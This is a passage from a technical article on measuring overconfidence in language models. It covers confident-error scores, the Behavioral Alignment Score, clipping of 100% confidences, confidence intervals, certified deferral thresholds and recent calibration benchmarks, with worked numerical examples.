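This sum includes both right and wrong answers. Models A and B have the same confidences, so both have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{13{,}417}/1000 = 0.116$. Dividing the excess over 1 by the standard deviation gives $z = 0.65$ for model A and $z = 26$ for model B. Martin-Maroto and colleagues convert $z$ into a "risk probability", $P_{\text{risk}} = \Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The result is 0.74 for model A and practically 1 for model B.

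They describe $\Phi(z)$ as the probability that a model's confidence values are risky, but it measures how unusual the result would be for a calibrated model. Model A's 0.74 means that a calibrated model with the same confidences would have a CSR of 1.075 or more about 26% of the time. It is not the probability that the model is overconfident, since a CSR of exactly 1, the perfect result, gives $z = 0$ and a risk probability of 0.5. Calculating the probability of overconfidence would also require an estimate of how common overconfidence is among such models.

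In one of Martin-Maroto and colleagues' experiments, on images of handwritten digits, the CSR was 1.02 with a standard deviation of 71, which is no evidence either way, yet the risk probability was 50%. Their tables give a risk probability of zero whenever the CSR is below 1. If chance pushes a calibrated model's CSR above 1 in half of all tests, its risk probability is spread evenly between 50% and 100% in those tests and is zero in the rest, so it averages about 37.5%. Martin-Maroto and colleagues take averages below 50% as confirmation that the method does not classify calibrated models as risky, but the averages are low largely because of the zeros.

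The test can also miss overconfidence at lower confidence levels. Model A makes 150 errors at 0.60, where its confidence implies 120. A calibrated model would make that many errors less than once in 1,000 tests. The CSR barely changes, because the 100 answers at 0.99 supply about three-quarters of its variance. Someone who cares only about the highest confidence levels may accept this, but an unremarkable result does not show that a model is calibrated.

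With few answers, the test can instead exaggerate the evidence. If a model gives ten answers at 0.99 confidence and gets one wrong, its CSR is 10, $z$ is 2.9 and the risk probability is 99.8%. But a calibrated model would make at least one error in ten such answers almost 10% of the time. The normal curve is a poor approximation here because the CSR is usually zero and occasionally very large.

### Simulations and real datasets

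Martin-Maroto and colleagues first tested the CSR on simulated answers. They combined ten ways of spreading confidence over the scale with eight relations between confidence and accuracy, and ran 100 tests of 1,000 answers for each combination. Three of the eight relations were overconfident, and in 27 of the 30 combinations that used them, the average risk probability was above 99%. On calibrated answers, the CSR exceeded 1 by more than three standard deviations in 17 of 3,000 separate tests, about four times as many as the normal curve predicts. Each of these tests used between 100 and 100,000 answers.

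The three exceptions all had many confidences close to 1, as many language models do. In one, answers with a confidence of 0.99 had an accuracy of only 0.90, so errors were ten times as common as the confidence implied. The CSR exceeded 1 by more than three standard deviations in only 26 of the 100 tests. A few answers with confidence extremely close to 1 can raise the standard deviation so much that even a large excess falls below that threshold. Martin-Maroto and colleagues' conclusion that the CSR detects overconfidence almost perfectly holds for most of their simulations, but not for the combinations that most resemble a very confident language model.

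They then used 15 real datasets, covering subjects such as credit defaults and image recognition. The models were XGBoost classifiers (combinations of many small decision trees) rather than language models. Without recalibration, the CSR exceeded 1 by more than one standard deviation on six datasets, and by more than three standard deviations on two of those. Platt scaling, which adjusts the confidences with an S-shaped curve, reduced these counts to three and zero.

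Isotonic regression raised them to 11 and 10. This method replaces the confidences with a rising step function fitted to a separate set of marked answers. The height of each step is the share of answers on that step that were right. If the top step contains only right answers, its confidence becomes 1, and any later error on that step is made at 100% confidence. On data from motion sensors, isotonic regression improved calibration by the usual measure, cutting the ECE from 0.0089 to 0.0041, but it raised the CSR from 3.4 to 31,256.

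The figure of 31,256 depends heavily on how Martin-Maroto and colleagues handled answers with a confidence of exactly 1. The CSR is undefined when any answer has this confidence, so they replaced every such value with $1 - 10^{-8}$. On the breast cancer dataset, the CSR after isotonic regression was 2.63 million, which is the error rate of 2.63% multiplied by $10^8$, so every error must have had a confidence of exactly 1 before the replacement. That finding is real and alarming, but the size of the number reflects the choice of $10^{-8}$.

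### Points for answering and for abstaining

The third score is based on a model's decision to answer a question or abstain, for example by saying "I don't know". Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Leaving a question blank then guarantees a zero, while a wild guess may be right, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this grading encourages models to guess.

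*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model the size of the deduction. In the paper's example, quoted in United Nations University's *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts*, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses 3 points and "I don't know" scores 0. In a talk of the same title, a co-author explains that testers can set the deduction according to the confidence they want and calls the resulting behavior "behavioral calibration".

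The deduction of 3 points follows from the threshold of 0.75. Let $t$ be the threshold and $p$ the probability that the answer is right. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

Multiplying the expected score by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) - (1-p)t = p - t$, so answering beats abstaining exactly when $p > t$. The deduction for a wrong answer, $t/(1-t)$, is 3 at $t = 0.75$, 9 at $t = 0.9$, and 99 at $t = 0.99$. A deduction of a quarter of a point corresponds to $t = 0.2$, the success rate of a blind guess among five options. The rule gives errors and missed right answers the same relative weights as the accept-or-withhold losses used with the Cutoff Calibration Error, but in different units.

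The following table applies the rule to the invented models. A person with threshold $t$ accepts every answer with a confidence of $t$ or more and ignores the rest.

| Threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | Answers accepted | Points from A | Points from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 1,000 | +458 | +458 |
| 0.70 | 2.33 | 700 | +297 | +197 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 500 | +195 | +45 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 300 | +90 | −210 |
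| 0.99 | 99 | 100 | 0 | −3,000 |

At a threshold of 0.90, model A gets 279 of its 300 accepted answers right and 21 wrong, for a total of 279 − 9 × 21 = +90. Model B gets 249 right and 51 wrong, for a total of 249 − 9 × 51 = −210, so a person with this threshold would do better to ignore model B. At 0.99, model A breaks even, as a calibrated model should when its confidence equals the threshold.

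Developers also use this kind of rule in training, with mixed success. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that an earlier method, which stated the confidence target in the prompt, failed to teach the model to change its behavior when the target changed. Asking the model for its confidence and applying the threshold afterwards avoids this problem, because the same stated confidence can be used with different thresholds.

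### The Behavioral Alignment Score

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, average the result of this rule over every threshold from 0 to 1. Their Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) gives all thresholds equal weight. An answer at confidence $c$ counts only for people whose threshold is $c$ or lower. If it is right, it earns 1 point for each of those thresholds:

$$\int_0^{c} 1\,dt = c.$$

If it is wrong, it costs $t/(1-t)$ at each of them:

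$$-\int_0^{c} \frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = c + \ln(1-c).$$

The BAS is the mean of these amounts over all answers, and higher is better. A right answer at 0.99 confidence scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −3.62, so one such error cancels more than three such right answers. A model that always abstains scores 0, and the maximum is 1.

Every answer, right or wrong, contributes its own confidence, and wrong answers also contribute the logarithm. The BAS is therefore the average confidence plus the sum of $\ln(1-c)$ over the wrong answers, divided by $n$:

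$$\mathrm{BAS}_A = 0.759 - 0.325 = 0.434, \qquad \mathrm{BAS}_B = 0.759 - 0.435 = 0.324.$$

The difference of 0.11 comes entirely from people with thresholds between 0.60 and 0.99. Thresholds between 0.90 and 0.99 make up only 9% of the scale but account for about 62% of the difference, because the penalty for an error is so large there.

A model maximizes its expected BAS by reporting its true probability of being right. If that probability is $p$, the expected score for reporting $c$ is $c + (1-p)\ln(1-c)$. Its slope, $1 - (1-p)/(1-c)$, is positive below $c = p$ and negative above it. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The OE and the CSR lack it, since a model can improve the OE, or avoid a high CSR, by understating its confidence.

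Half of the thresholds in the average are below 0.5, but few people would act on an answer that is more likely wrong than right. Wu and colleagues therefore also report versions that give more weight to high thresholds, in proportion to $t$ or $t^2$. Under any positive weighting, a model still does best by reporting its true confidence. The gap between models A and B grows from 0.11 with equal weights to 0.20 with weights proportional to $t$ and 0.27 with weights proportional to $t^2$. On a mathematics test, GPT-4o's score fell from −5.06 to −9.51 and −13.61 under the same weightings. However, the weighting never changed the ranking of the three models on any of the three tests for which Wu and colleagues report all the weightings.

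### A benchmark of twelve models

Wu and colleagues asked 12 models to give an answer and a confidence in the same reply. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025), so the scores do not cover the newest systems. The questions came from SimpleQA (short factual questions), MedQA (medical exam questions), and two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

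On MedQA, every model had a positive BAS, from 0.39 to 0.76. On SimpleQA, every model's BAS was negative, from −0.48 to −3.86, so people with thresholds spread evenly over the scale would, on average, have done better ignoring the answers. On AIME, scores ranged from −6.52 for Phi-4 to 0.57 for GPT-oss-120b. Larger and more accurate models usually scored better, with clear exceptions. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 answered more questions correctly than GPT-oss-120b (19.4% against 12.0%) but had a lower score (−2.97 against −0.66).

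Some pairs of models had nearly equal accuracy and ECE but very different scores on SimpleQA:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 19.4% | 0.681 | −2.97 |
| Mistral Medium | 20.2% | 0.688 | −1.26 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.9% | 0.842 | −3.86 |
| Mistral Small | 10.9% | 0.826 | −1.63 |

Wu and colleagues attribute the difference between Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium to Llama 3.3 giving more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 1. The scores allow a rough estimate of these confidences. If both models were overconfident throughout, their average confidences were about 0.88 and 0.89. The formula then gives a geometric mean of $1-c$ over the wrong answers of about 0.008 for Llama 3.3 and 0.07 for Mistral Medium, so a typical wrong answer had a confidence of about 99% for Llama 3.3 and 93% for Mistral Medium.

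They found a similar gap on AIME, where the ECEs were 0.528 and 0.548 and the scores were −3.81 and −1.42. That comparison is weaker evidence because the test has only 60 questions and Mistral Medium got 30.0% of them right, compared with 8.3% for Llama 3.3.

How the tester asks for confidence can affect the score as much as the choice of model. When Wu and colleagues asked for three candidate answers with a probability for each, and kept the most probable, Llama 3.3's score on SimpleQA rose from −2.97 to −0.25. Accuracy hardly changed in the five models they tested this way.

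Isotonic regression also helped, raising Llama 3.3's score to 0.02 and cutting its ECE from 0.681 to 0.015. The same method had produced enormous CSRs on the XGBoost classifiers, probably because they were more accurate. They were right about 86% of the time on average, so the top step was quite likely to contain only right answers. Language models were wrong on most SimpleQA questions, even at high confidence, so the method lowered their confidence drastically.

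Llama 3.3's recalibrated confidences were well calibrated but not very useful, because they were low for almost every answer and barely helped people find the right ones. Their BAS was 0.02, the same as that of a model that is right 19.4% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.194 for every answer.

### Log loss and the Brier score

Forecasters already had two proper scoring rules, the Brier score and the log loss. The log loss is $-\ln c$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, and lower is better. The table compares the penalty for one wrong answer under each score, before averaging.

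| Confidence of the wrong answer | Brier score | BAS | Log loss | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 1.40 | 2.30 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 3.62 | 4.61 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1.00 | 5.91 | 6.91 | 1,000 |

The Brier score gives nearly the same penalty to an error made at 0.99 confidence as to one made at 0.999, because its penalty cannot exceed 1. Under the BAS and the log loss, each additional nine in the confidence adds about 2.3 to the penalty, and under the CSR it multiplies the penalty by ten. Model A has a Brier score of 0.171 and a log loss of 0.507, and model B has a Brier score of 0.194 and a log loss of 0.633.

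Wu and colleagues argue that the log loss treats overconfidence and underconfidence symmetrically, whereas the BAS mainly penalizes overconfidence. In one of their examples, two models each answer two questions and get one right. One model states a confidence of 0.999 for both answers, and the other states 0.001. Both models have a log loss of 3.45 and a Brier score of 0.50, but the first has a BAS of −2.45 and the second has a BAS of about 0. The second model is useless, but it does little harm because hardly anyone would act on its answers.

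The distinction mattered little for real language models, because the BAS and the log loss were highly correlated across the models and tests in the benchmark. Wu and colleagues attribute this correlation to models being overconfident far more often than underconfident. A tester who already reports the log loss would mainly gain a score that is easier to interpret, because it can be read as the points earned by people with different thresholds.

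Wu and colleagues also list a derivation from decisions as unique to their score, but the Brier score has one too. Multiplying the payoffs of the answer-or-abstain rule by $1-t$ gives $1-t$ for a right answer and $-t$ for a wrong one, and leaves the best decision at each threshold unchanged. Averaging over thresholds then gives $c - c^2/2$ for a right answer and $-c^2/2$ for a wrong one. In both cases, this is half the difference between the mark and the squared error. The two scores therefore use the same decisions with different payoffs. The Brier score limits the penalty for an error to 1 at every threshold, while the BAS fixes the reward for a right answer at 1 and lets the penalty for an error grow without limit as $t$ approaches 1.

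### Answers at 100%

At a confidence of exactly 1, computing the CSR would require dividing by zero, and a wrong answer would give a BAS of minus infinity. Language models often output a confidence of 1, as GPT-6 Luna Decisions did for more than half of its answers in the medical benchmark. Testers therefore clip the confidences, replacing any above a chosen limit with that limit. Martin-Maroto and colleagues use a limit of $1 - 10^{-8}$, and Wu and colleagues use 0.9999.

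The choice of limit can affect the result more than the choice of model. Suppose models A and B had stated a confidence of 1 on the 100 answers they gave at 0.99, and each answer's correctness stayed the same.

| Clipping limit | CSR: A | CSR: B | BAS: A | BAS: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.075 | 4.0 | 0.434 | 0.324 |
| 0.999 | 1.975 | 31.9 | 0.433 | 0.253 |
| 0.9999 | 10.98 | 310.9 | 0.431 | 0.182 |
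| $1 - 10^{-8}$ | 100,001 | 3,100,001 | 0.421 | −0.104 |

The BAS is much less sensitive to the limit than the CSR is. Raising the limit from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies model B's CSR by eight and lowers its BAS by 0.07. Model A has only one error among these 100 answers, so its BAS barely changes, but its CSR rises from 1.075 to 1.975. Its risk probability rises from 0.74 to 99.9%, although a calibrated model would make at least one error in 100 answers at 0.999 confidence about 10% of the time.

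Martin-Maroto and colleagues write that the choice of limit does not seem to affect the risk probability when the limit is close enough to 1, but they leave a full analysis for later. Even with such a limit, clipped values can inflate the standard deviation so much that the test has no power. After isotonic regression, the standard deviation was 67 on a bank marketing dataset and 71 on the handwritten digits, so only a very large excess could have counted as evidence of overconfidence.

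Clipping also affects the published BAS results. Phi-4 got 15% of the AIME questions right and had an ECE of 0.847, so it stated close to 100% confidence on nearly every question. Its BAS was −6.52. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 100% would score −6.83 with confidence clipped at 0.9999, −4.87 with the limit at 0.999, and −10.74 with the limit at 0.999999. Phi-4's score shows that it was severely overconfident, but the size of the score depends mostly on the limit.

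The OE stays finite at $c=1$ because it doesn't divide by $1-c$ or take its logarithm. For the same reason, it penalizes errors made at confidence 0.99 and 1 almost equally.

When models state whole percentages, 0.995 is a defensible limit because a stated 100% may be any value above 99.5% rounded up. This limit would give model B a CSR of 7.1 and a BAS of 0.303. A limit closer to 1 may suit token probabilities better because they have more decimal places. Testers should report the limit, how many answers it changed, and how many of those were wrong. Otherwise readers cannot compare results. For example, model A has a CSR of 10.98 when clipped at 0.9999, which looks worse than model B's 4.0 when clipped at 0.99.

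## How much data a confident-error rate needs

A calibrated model makes so few confident errors that a single one can decide its CSR. Simply counting errors above a confidence threshold has the same problem. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 100 answers at 0.99 confidence makes no errors in 37% of such tests, one error in 37%, and two or more in 26%. Three testers could therefore report error rates of 0%, 1% and 2% for the same model. At 0.60 confidence, 100 answers contain about 40 errors, so two more or fewer change the count by only about 5%.

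The precision of a measured error rate depends much more on the number of errors than on the number of answers. A count of $k$ rare errors varies by about $\sqrt{k}$ from test to test, so a tester needs about 100 errors to measure the rate to within a fifth of its value. At an error rate of 1%, collecting 100 errors takes about 10,000 answers above the threshold.

### The exact interval

When a tester finds $k$ errors among $n$ confident answers, the Clopper–Pearson interval gives the range of true error rates compatible with that count. Its upper end $p_U$ is the rate at which $k$ or fewer errors would occur only 2.5% of the time. Its lower end $p_L$ is the rate at which $k$ or more would occur only 2.5% of the time:

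$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p_U^{\,j}(1-p_U)^{n-j}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p_L^{\,j}(1-p_L)^{n-j}=0.025.$$

Statistical software solves both equations with the beta distribution, taking $p_L$ as the 2.5% point with parameters $k$ and $n-k+1$, and $p_U$ as the 97.5% point with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$. The range from $p_L$ to $p_U$ is a 95% confidence interval, where "confidence" describes the statistical procedure, not the model's confidence in its answers. The table gives this interval for the two invented models and for two models from the medical benchmark.

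| Answers counted | Errors | Measured rate | 95% interval | Rate implied by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A at 0.99 | 1 of 100 | 1.0% | 0.03% to 5.4% | 1.0% |
| Model B at 0.99 | 31 of 100 | 31% | 22% to 41% | 1.0% |
| Kev 4B at 0.90 or above | 6 of 199 | 3.0% | 1.1% to 6.4% | 5.9% |
| JEV at 0.90 or above | 15 of 877 | 1.7% | 1.0% to 2.8% | 1.8% |

A hundred answers are enough to show that model B is overconfident but far too few to show that model A is well calibrated, because A's true error rate could be five times what its confidence implies. Kev 4B made half as many errors as expected, but the implied rate of 5.9% lies inside its interval, so chance could explain the apparent underconfidence. JEV's and Kev's intervals also overlap, and the counts do not show which model is wrong more often above 0.90 confidence. Freyer and colleagues published Wilson's approximate interval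 for JEV, 1.04% to 2.80%, which is almost the same as the one here.

### Answers without a single error

Suppose a model makes no errors in $n$ confident answers. If its true error rate were $p$, the chance of that would be $(1-p)^n$. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below $p$, the tester needs this chance to be at most 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \leq 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

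For $p = 0.01$ this gives 299 answers, and for $p = 0.001$ it gives 2,995. Since $\ln 0.05$ is close to −3, the limit after $n$ answers without an error is about $3/n$, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Each error raises the requirement:

| Errors found | Answers needed for a rate below 10% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 | 6,294 |

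Only answers above the threshold count toward the sample. Model A gives a confidence of 0.99 to one answer in ten, so collecting 299 such answers takes about 2,990 questions, and collecting 2,995 takes about 29,950. The medical benchmark has 1,273 questions, which is too few to support a claim of fewer than one error in 1,000, even if a model answered all of them confidently and correctly.

Planning for zero errors is also optimistic. A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, gives 299 answers without an error only 22% of the time. A tester who expects an occasional mistake should collect enough answers to show that the rate is below the limit even with a few errors.

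### When the answer key is wrong

More answers reduce random variation but do nothing about wrong answer keys. Suppose 1% of the keys are wrong and each one turns a right answer into an apparent error. A model with a true error rate of 0.5% then measures

$$0.005 + 0.995 \times 0.01 = 0.01495,$$

or about 1.5%, three times the truth. At a confidence of 0.60, the same faulty keys change an error rate of 40% to 40.6%. A larger test would narrow the interval around 1.5%, and the tester would become more certain of the wrong figure.

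Answer-key errors of this size are common. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) searched for them using a statistical model of how test-takers respond to each question. Of the items it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest, and even 3% is six times the true error rate in the example. Errors also spread when new benchmarks copy the labels of old ones, as they often do. *HLE-Verified* (2026) revised Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard expert questions, and the measured accuracy of eight models rose by 7 to 10 percentage points on average.

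Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, show the effect on a small scale. They asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 trivia questions, had each model state its confidence with its answer, and checked every answer that the automatic marker had rejected. The marker had rejected "Hazell" where the key had "James Hazell", and one key wrongly listed the tennis player Jimmy Connors as having ten Grand Slam titles instead of eight. Correcting the marks raised accuracy by four points for DeepSeek and three for Sonnet. Together with dropping one disputed question, this cut DeepSeek's errors from 14 to nine and Sonnet's from 12 to eight. Re-marking also changed the confident-error figures in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, the audit of question-answering agents.

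Checking only the rejected answers can lower the error count but never raise it, since wrong answers that the marker accepted go uncounted. At high confidence this bias is usually much smaller than the one the check removes, but a careful tester would also check a sample of the accepted answers. Either check may need more than one expert. In *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), clinicians answered questions from MedQA, the source of the medical benchmark, before and after seeing the official answer. Their answers overlapped by about 50% before and 75% after. Freyer and colleagues kept MedQA's original answer keys, and if 1% of these were wrong, about nine of JEV's 15 confident errors could be marking errors.

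### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A threshold chosen because it gave the lowest error rate will usually have a higher error rate on new questions. It is better to require the upper end of the interval, rather than the measured rate, to stay below the target. The version below comes from Shen (2026), *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, where deferral means passing a question to a person.

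1. Fix a target error rate, such as 20%, and a tolerated probability of failure $\delta$, such as 5%.
2. Mark the model's answers to a held-out set of questions drawn from the same source as the questions to come.
3. List the distinct confidence values in that set as candidate thresholds, and let $K$ be their number.
4. For each candidate, count the answers at or above it and the errors among them.
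5. Compute the highest error rate compatible with that count, using the Clopper–Pearson upper limit with $\delta/K$ in place of 0.025.
6. Choose the lowest threshold whose limit is at or below the target. If there is none, send every question to a person.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error rate among accepted answers is then no higher than the target. The 5% limits the chance that an unrepresentative held-out sample makes this guarantee fail, and the 20% limits the error rate among the answers the program later accepts.

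Dividing $\delta$ by $K$ corrects for testing several thresholds, any of which might look safe by chance. With 20 candidates, a tester needs 597 answers without an error to certify a rate below 1%, about twice the 299 needed for a threshold fixed in advance. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), an earlier version of the method, tests only about $\log_2 m$ thresholds for $m$ marked answers, or eight for 200 answers, so it divides $\delta$ by a smaller number.

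Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tried 100 thresholds with a target error rate of 10% and a $\delta$ of 5%, without correcting for the search by dividing $\delta$ among them. Over 500 random splits of a set of science questions, the error rate exceeded the target in 9% to 11% of trials, depending on the model. They attribute the excess to a loose bound on a small sample, but a loose bound would make failures rarer. The uncorrected search is a likelier cause, along with random variation in the error rate measured on each test half.

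Models A and B have five confidence values, so $\delta/K$ is 0.01. If the target error rate is 10%, model A's 0.90 threshold fails, because the measured error rate there is 7.0% but its upper limit is 11.2%. At 0.99 the upper limit is 6.5%, so the program may accept those answers, which are a tenth of the total. Model B's measured error rate is above 10% at every threshold, so a person has to check all of its answers.

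Errors in the held-out set's answer keys mostly make this procedure stricter. When Salem and colleagues flipped marks at random, most flips marked right answers as wrong, because there were more right answers to flip. With 5% of marks flipped, Qwen3-4B's coverage fell from 85% to 57%, and with 10% flipped it fell to 8.5%, while the true error rate among accepted answers dropped almost to zero. A lenient grader would have the opposite effect, because it would hide real errors and the procedure would certify a threshold that is too low.

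### Certified deferral in small models

Shen applied the procedure to 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions, and stated a whole-number confidence. For each of the 22 pairs of model and test, 200 questions served to choose the threshold, and 1,271 or 617 others to check it. With a target of 20% and a $\delta$ of 5%, only three pairs received a threshold:

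| Model and test | Coverage | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC-Challenge | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

No pair qualified at the 10% target, even though the first had a real error rate of 8.1%. The reason is the small sample of 200 questions. The models used about 20 distinct confidence values on average. With $K = 20$, a tester can certify all 200 answers at the 10% target only if at most eight are wrong, a measured rate of 4%. At the 20% target, the limit is 24 errors.

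Shen regards a refusal as useful because it returns the decision to a person when the evidence is limited. But a refusal doesn't show that the model is unsafe. Gemma 3 12B received no threshold on ARC-Challenge, although accepting all its test answers would have produced an error rate of 10.8%, the same as for Qwen2.5-7B's accepted answers. With 200 questions, a few unlucky errors are enough to determine which of two such models gets a threshold.

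For example, Qwen2.5-14B's certified threshold on TruthfulQA was 0.702, measured after Platt scaling. The model gave a wrong answer to a legal question about domestic violence with 0.90 confidence. Scaling lowered this to 0.696, below the threshold, so the program deferred the question.

### What recalibration cannot fix

Platt scaling reduced the ECE of the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 0.497 to 0.022 on the science questions, but the model was still wrong on two-thirds of them and no threshold qualified. Shen proves that recalibration doesn't help here because a strictly increasing adjustment keeps the answers in the same order. Any threshold applied afterwards therefore selects the same answers, with the same errors, as some threshold could have selected before.

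Another result concerns temperature scaling, a common method that divides the logit of the confidence by a constant $T$:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}, \qquad z = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

If the stated confidence $c$ is above 0.5, $z$ is positive, and $\hat{c}$ stays above 0.5 however large $T$ is. If a model's confidence is always above 0.5 and its accuracy is below 0.5, its ECE after temperature scaling is therefore at least 0.5 minus its accuracy. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-0.5B was right 22.4% of the time, so its minimum ECE was 0.276, and temperature scaling left it at 0.283. Eight of the 22 pairs ended close to their minimum. Platt scaling adds a constant to the scaled logit, which can push confidence below 0.5.

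There is also a minimum share of questions that any method must withhold. Let $\mu$ be the model's overall error rate and $\alpha$ the target. In the best case, every withheld answer is a wrong one. Withholding a share $a$ of all answers then leaves $\mu - a$ errors among $1 - a$ answers, and keeping that ratio at or below $\alpha$ requires

$$a \geq \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) calculates the minimum share of outputs a model must withhold to meet a 10% error target on a task of finding names in text. A model with a 24% error rate must withhold at least 15.6% of its outputs, and a model with a 42% error rate must withhold at least 35.6%. Models A and B, which both have a 27.1% error rate, would have to withhold at least 19%. Model A withholds 90% at its certified threshold because its confidence ranks answers imperfectly and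 the sample is small.

### Accepted answers and all questions

A limit on errors as a share of all questions is a much weaker guarantee than a limit on the error rate among accepted answers. Model B's 31 errors at 0.99 are 3.1% of its 1,000 answers, so a program that accepted only answers at 0.99 could meet a limit of 5% of all questions even though 31% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that conformal abstention, a method for deciding when a model should withhold an answer, bounds the probability of releasing a wrong answer, which is the weaker guarantee.

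The weaker guarantee is easier to prove because raising the threshold can only remove confident errors, so their share of all questions never rises. The error rate among accepted answers can rise, as model B's does between 0.90 and 0.99. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains that conformal risk control, a widely used method, relies on the loss moving in one direction as the threshold rises and bounds the loss's expected value. That bound holds on average over possible held-out samples, so an unlucky sample can still produce a threshold at which the loss exceeds the limit. The Clopper–Pearson procedure caps the probability of this.

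Methods with similar names can offer different guarantees. Salem and colleagues also call their procedure conformal risk control, but it uses Clopper–Pearson limits on the error rate among accepted answers. Other conformal methods guarantee that a set of several answers contains an acceptable one. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this guarantee from one on the error rate of individually accepted answers.

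*SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2026) bounds the error rate among accepted clicks for models that operate a computer by clicking on the screen, where a wrong click might approve a payment. It executes clicks whose uncertainty is below a certified level and passes the rest to a stronger model.

### When the questions change

Like the guarantee for histogram binning, these guarantees no longer hold when new questions come from a different source. Shen applied thresholds chosen on the science questions to TruthfulQA, and all five models tested exceeded the 20% target. Qwen2.5-14B exceeded it by only 1.3 percentage points, but about half of the answers accepted from Llama 3.1 8B were wrong.

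A change in the mix of questions alone can make a threshold fail. Salem and colleagues chose a threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, then tested it on a set in which half were hard. The share of trials in which Qwen3-4B exceeded the 10% target rose from 11% to 47%, although its average error rate stayed just below the target, at 9.9%. They had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which might itself have caused the failures, but the share was still 31% when they used another model's confidence. Setting a separate threshold for each level of difficulty reduced the share to 2% or less.

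A threshold may need to be reset even when the questions stay the same. When Salem and colleagues changed the prompt so that Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, the error rate among answers that passed the old threshold rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. A new threshold, chosen on answers to the new prompt, lowered the rate to 6.7% but cut coverage from 67% to 36%.

The remedy is to mark new answers, and the minimum number follows from the earlier table. When Llama 3.1 8B was moved from a harder test to the science questions, 25 marked answers from the new test were too few to certify an error rate within the 10% target, because even if all 25 were right, the true rate could be 11%. With 50 marked answers, the model could answer 28% of the questions within the target, and with 500 it could answer 70%.

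## How often current language models are confidently wrong

Outside testers have reported rates of confident error from under 2% to about 70%. Their tests differ in the models, the questions, the confidence threshold and which of the three rates they use. JEV, the best decision model in the medical benchmark, is near the low end, with errors in 1.7% of the answers it gave at a confidence of 0.90 or above. A small language model that Apple builds into its devices is near the high end. The figures come from outside testers because the developers' documents that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked contain no calibration results.

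### Fifteen models on 200 private questions

ConfidenceBench has 200 multiple-choice questions, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote without help from a language model and keep private so that developers cannot train on them. The questions are split evenly among spatial puzzles, exact calculations, questions asking for a particular word in a well-known book, and questions about facts that hardly anyone could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each answered the whole set three times.

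The main measure is the Brier score, where random guessing at 25% confidence scores 0.1875 and lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367. One human volunteer, who had a minute per question and internet access, scored 0.105 and had a lower ECE (0.053) than any of the models. One person's single run is a weak basis for comparison, and the two leading models' scores varied between runs by more than the 0.002 separating them from the volunteer.

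The published results do not include an error rate above a threshold, but a Brier score sets a limit on one. A wrong answer at confidence $c$ adds $c^2$ to the sum of squared errors. If a share $s$ of all answers is wrong at a confidence of $\tau$ or more, the Brier score is therefore at least $s\tau^2$, and

$$s \leq \frac{\text{Brier score}}{\tau^2}.$$

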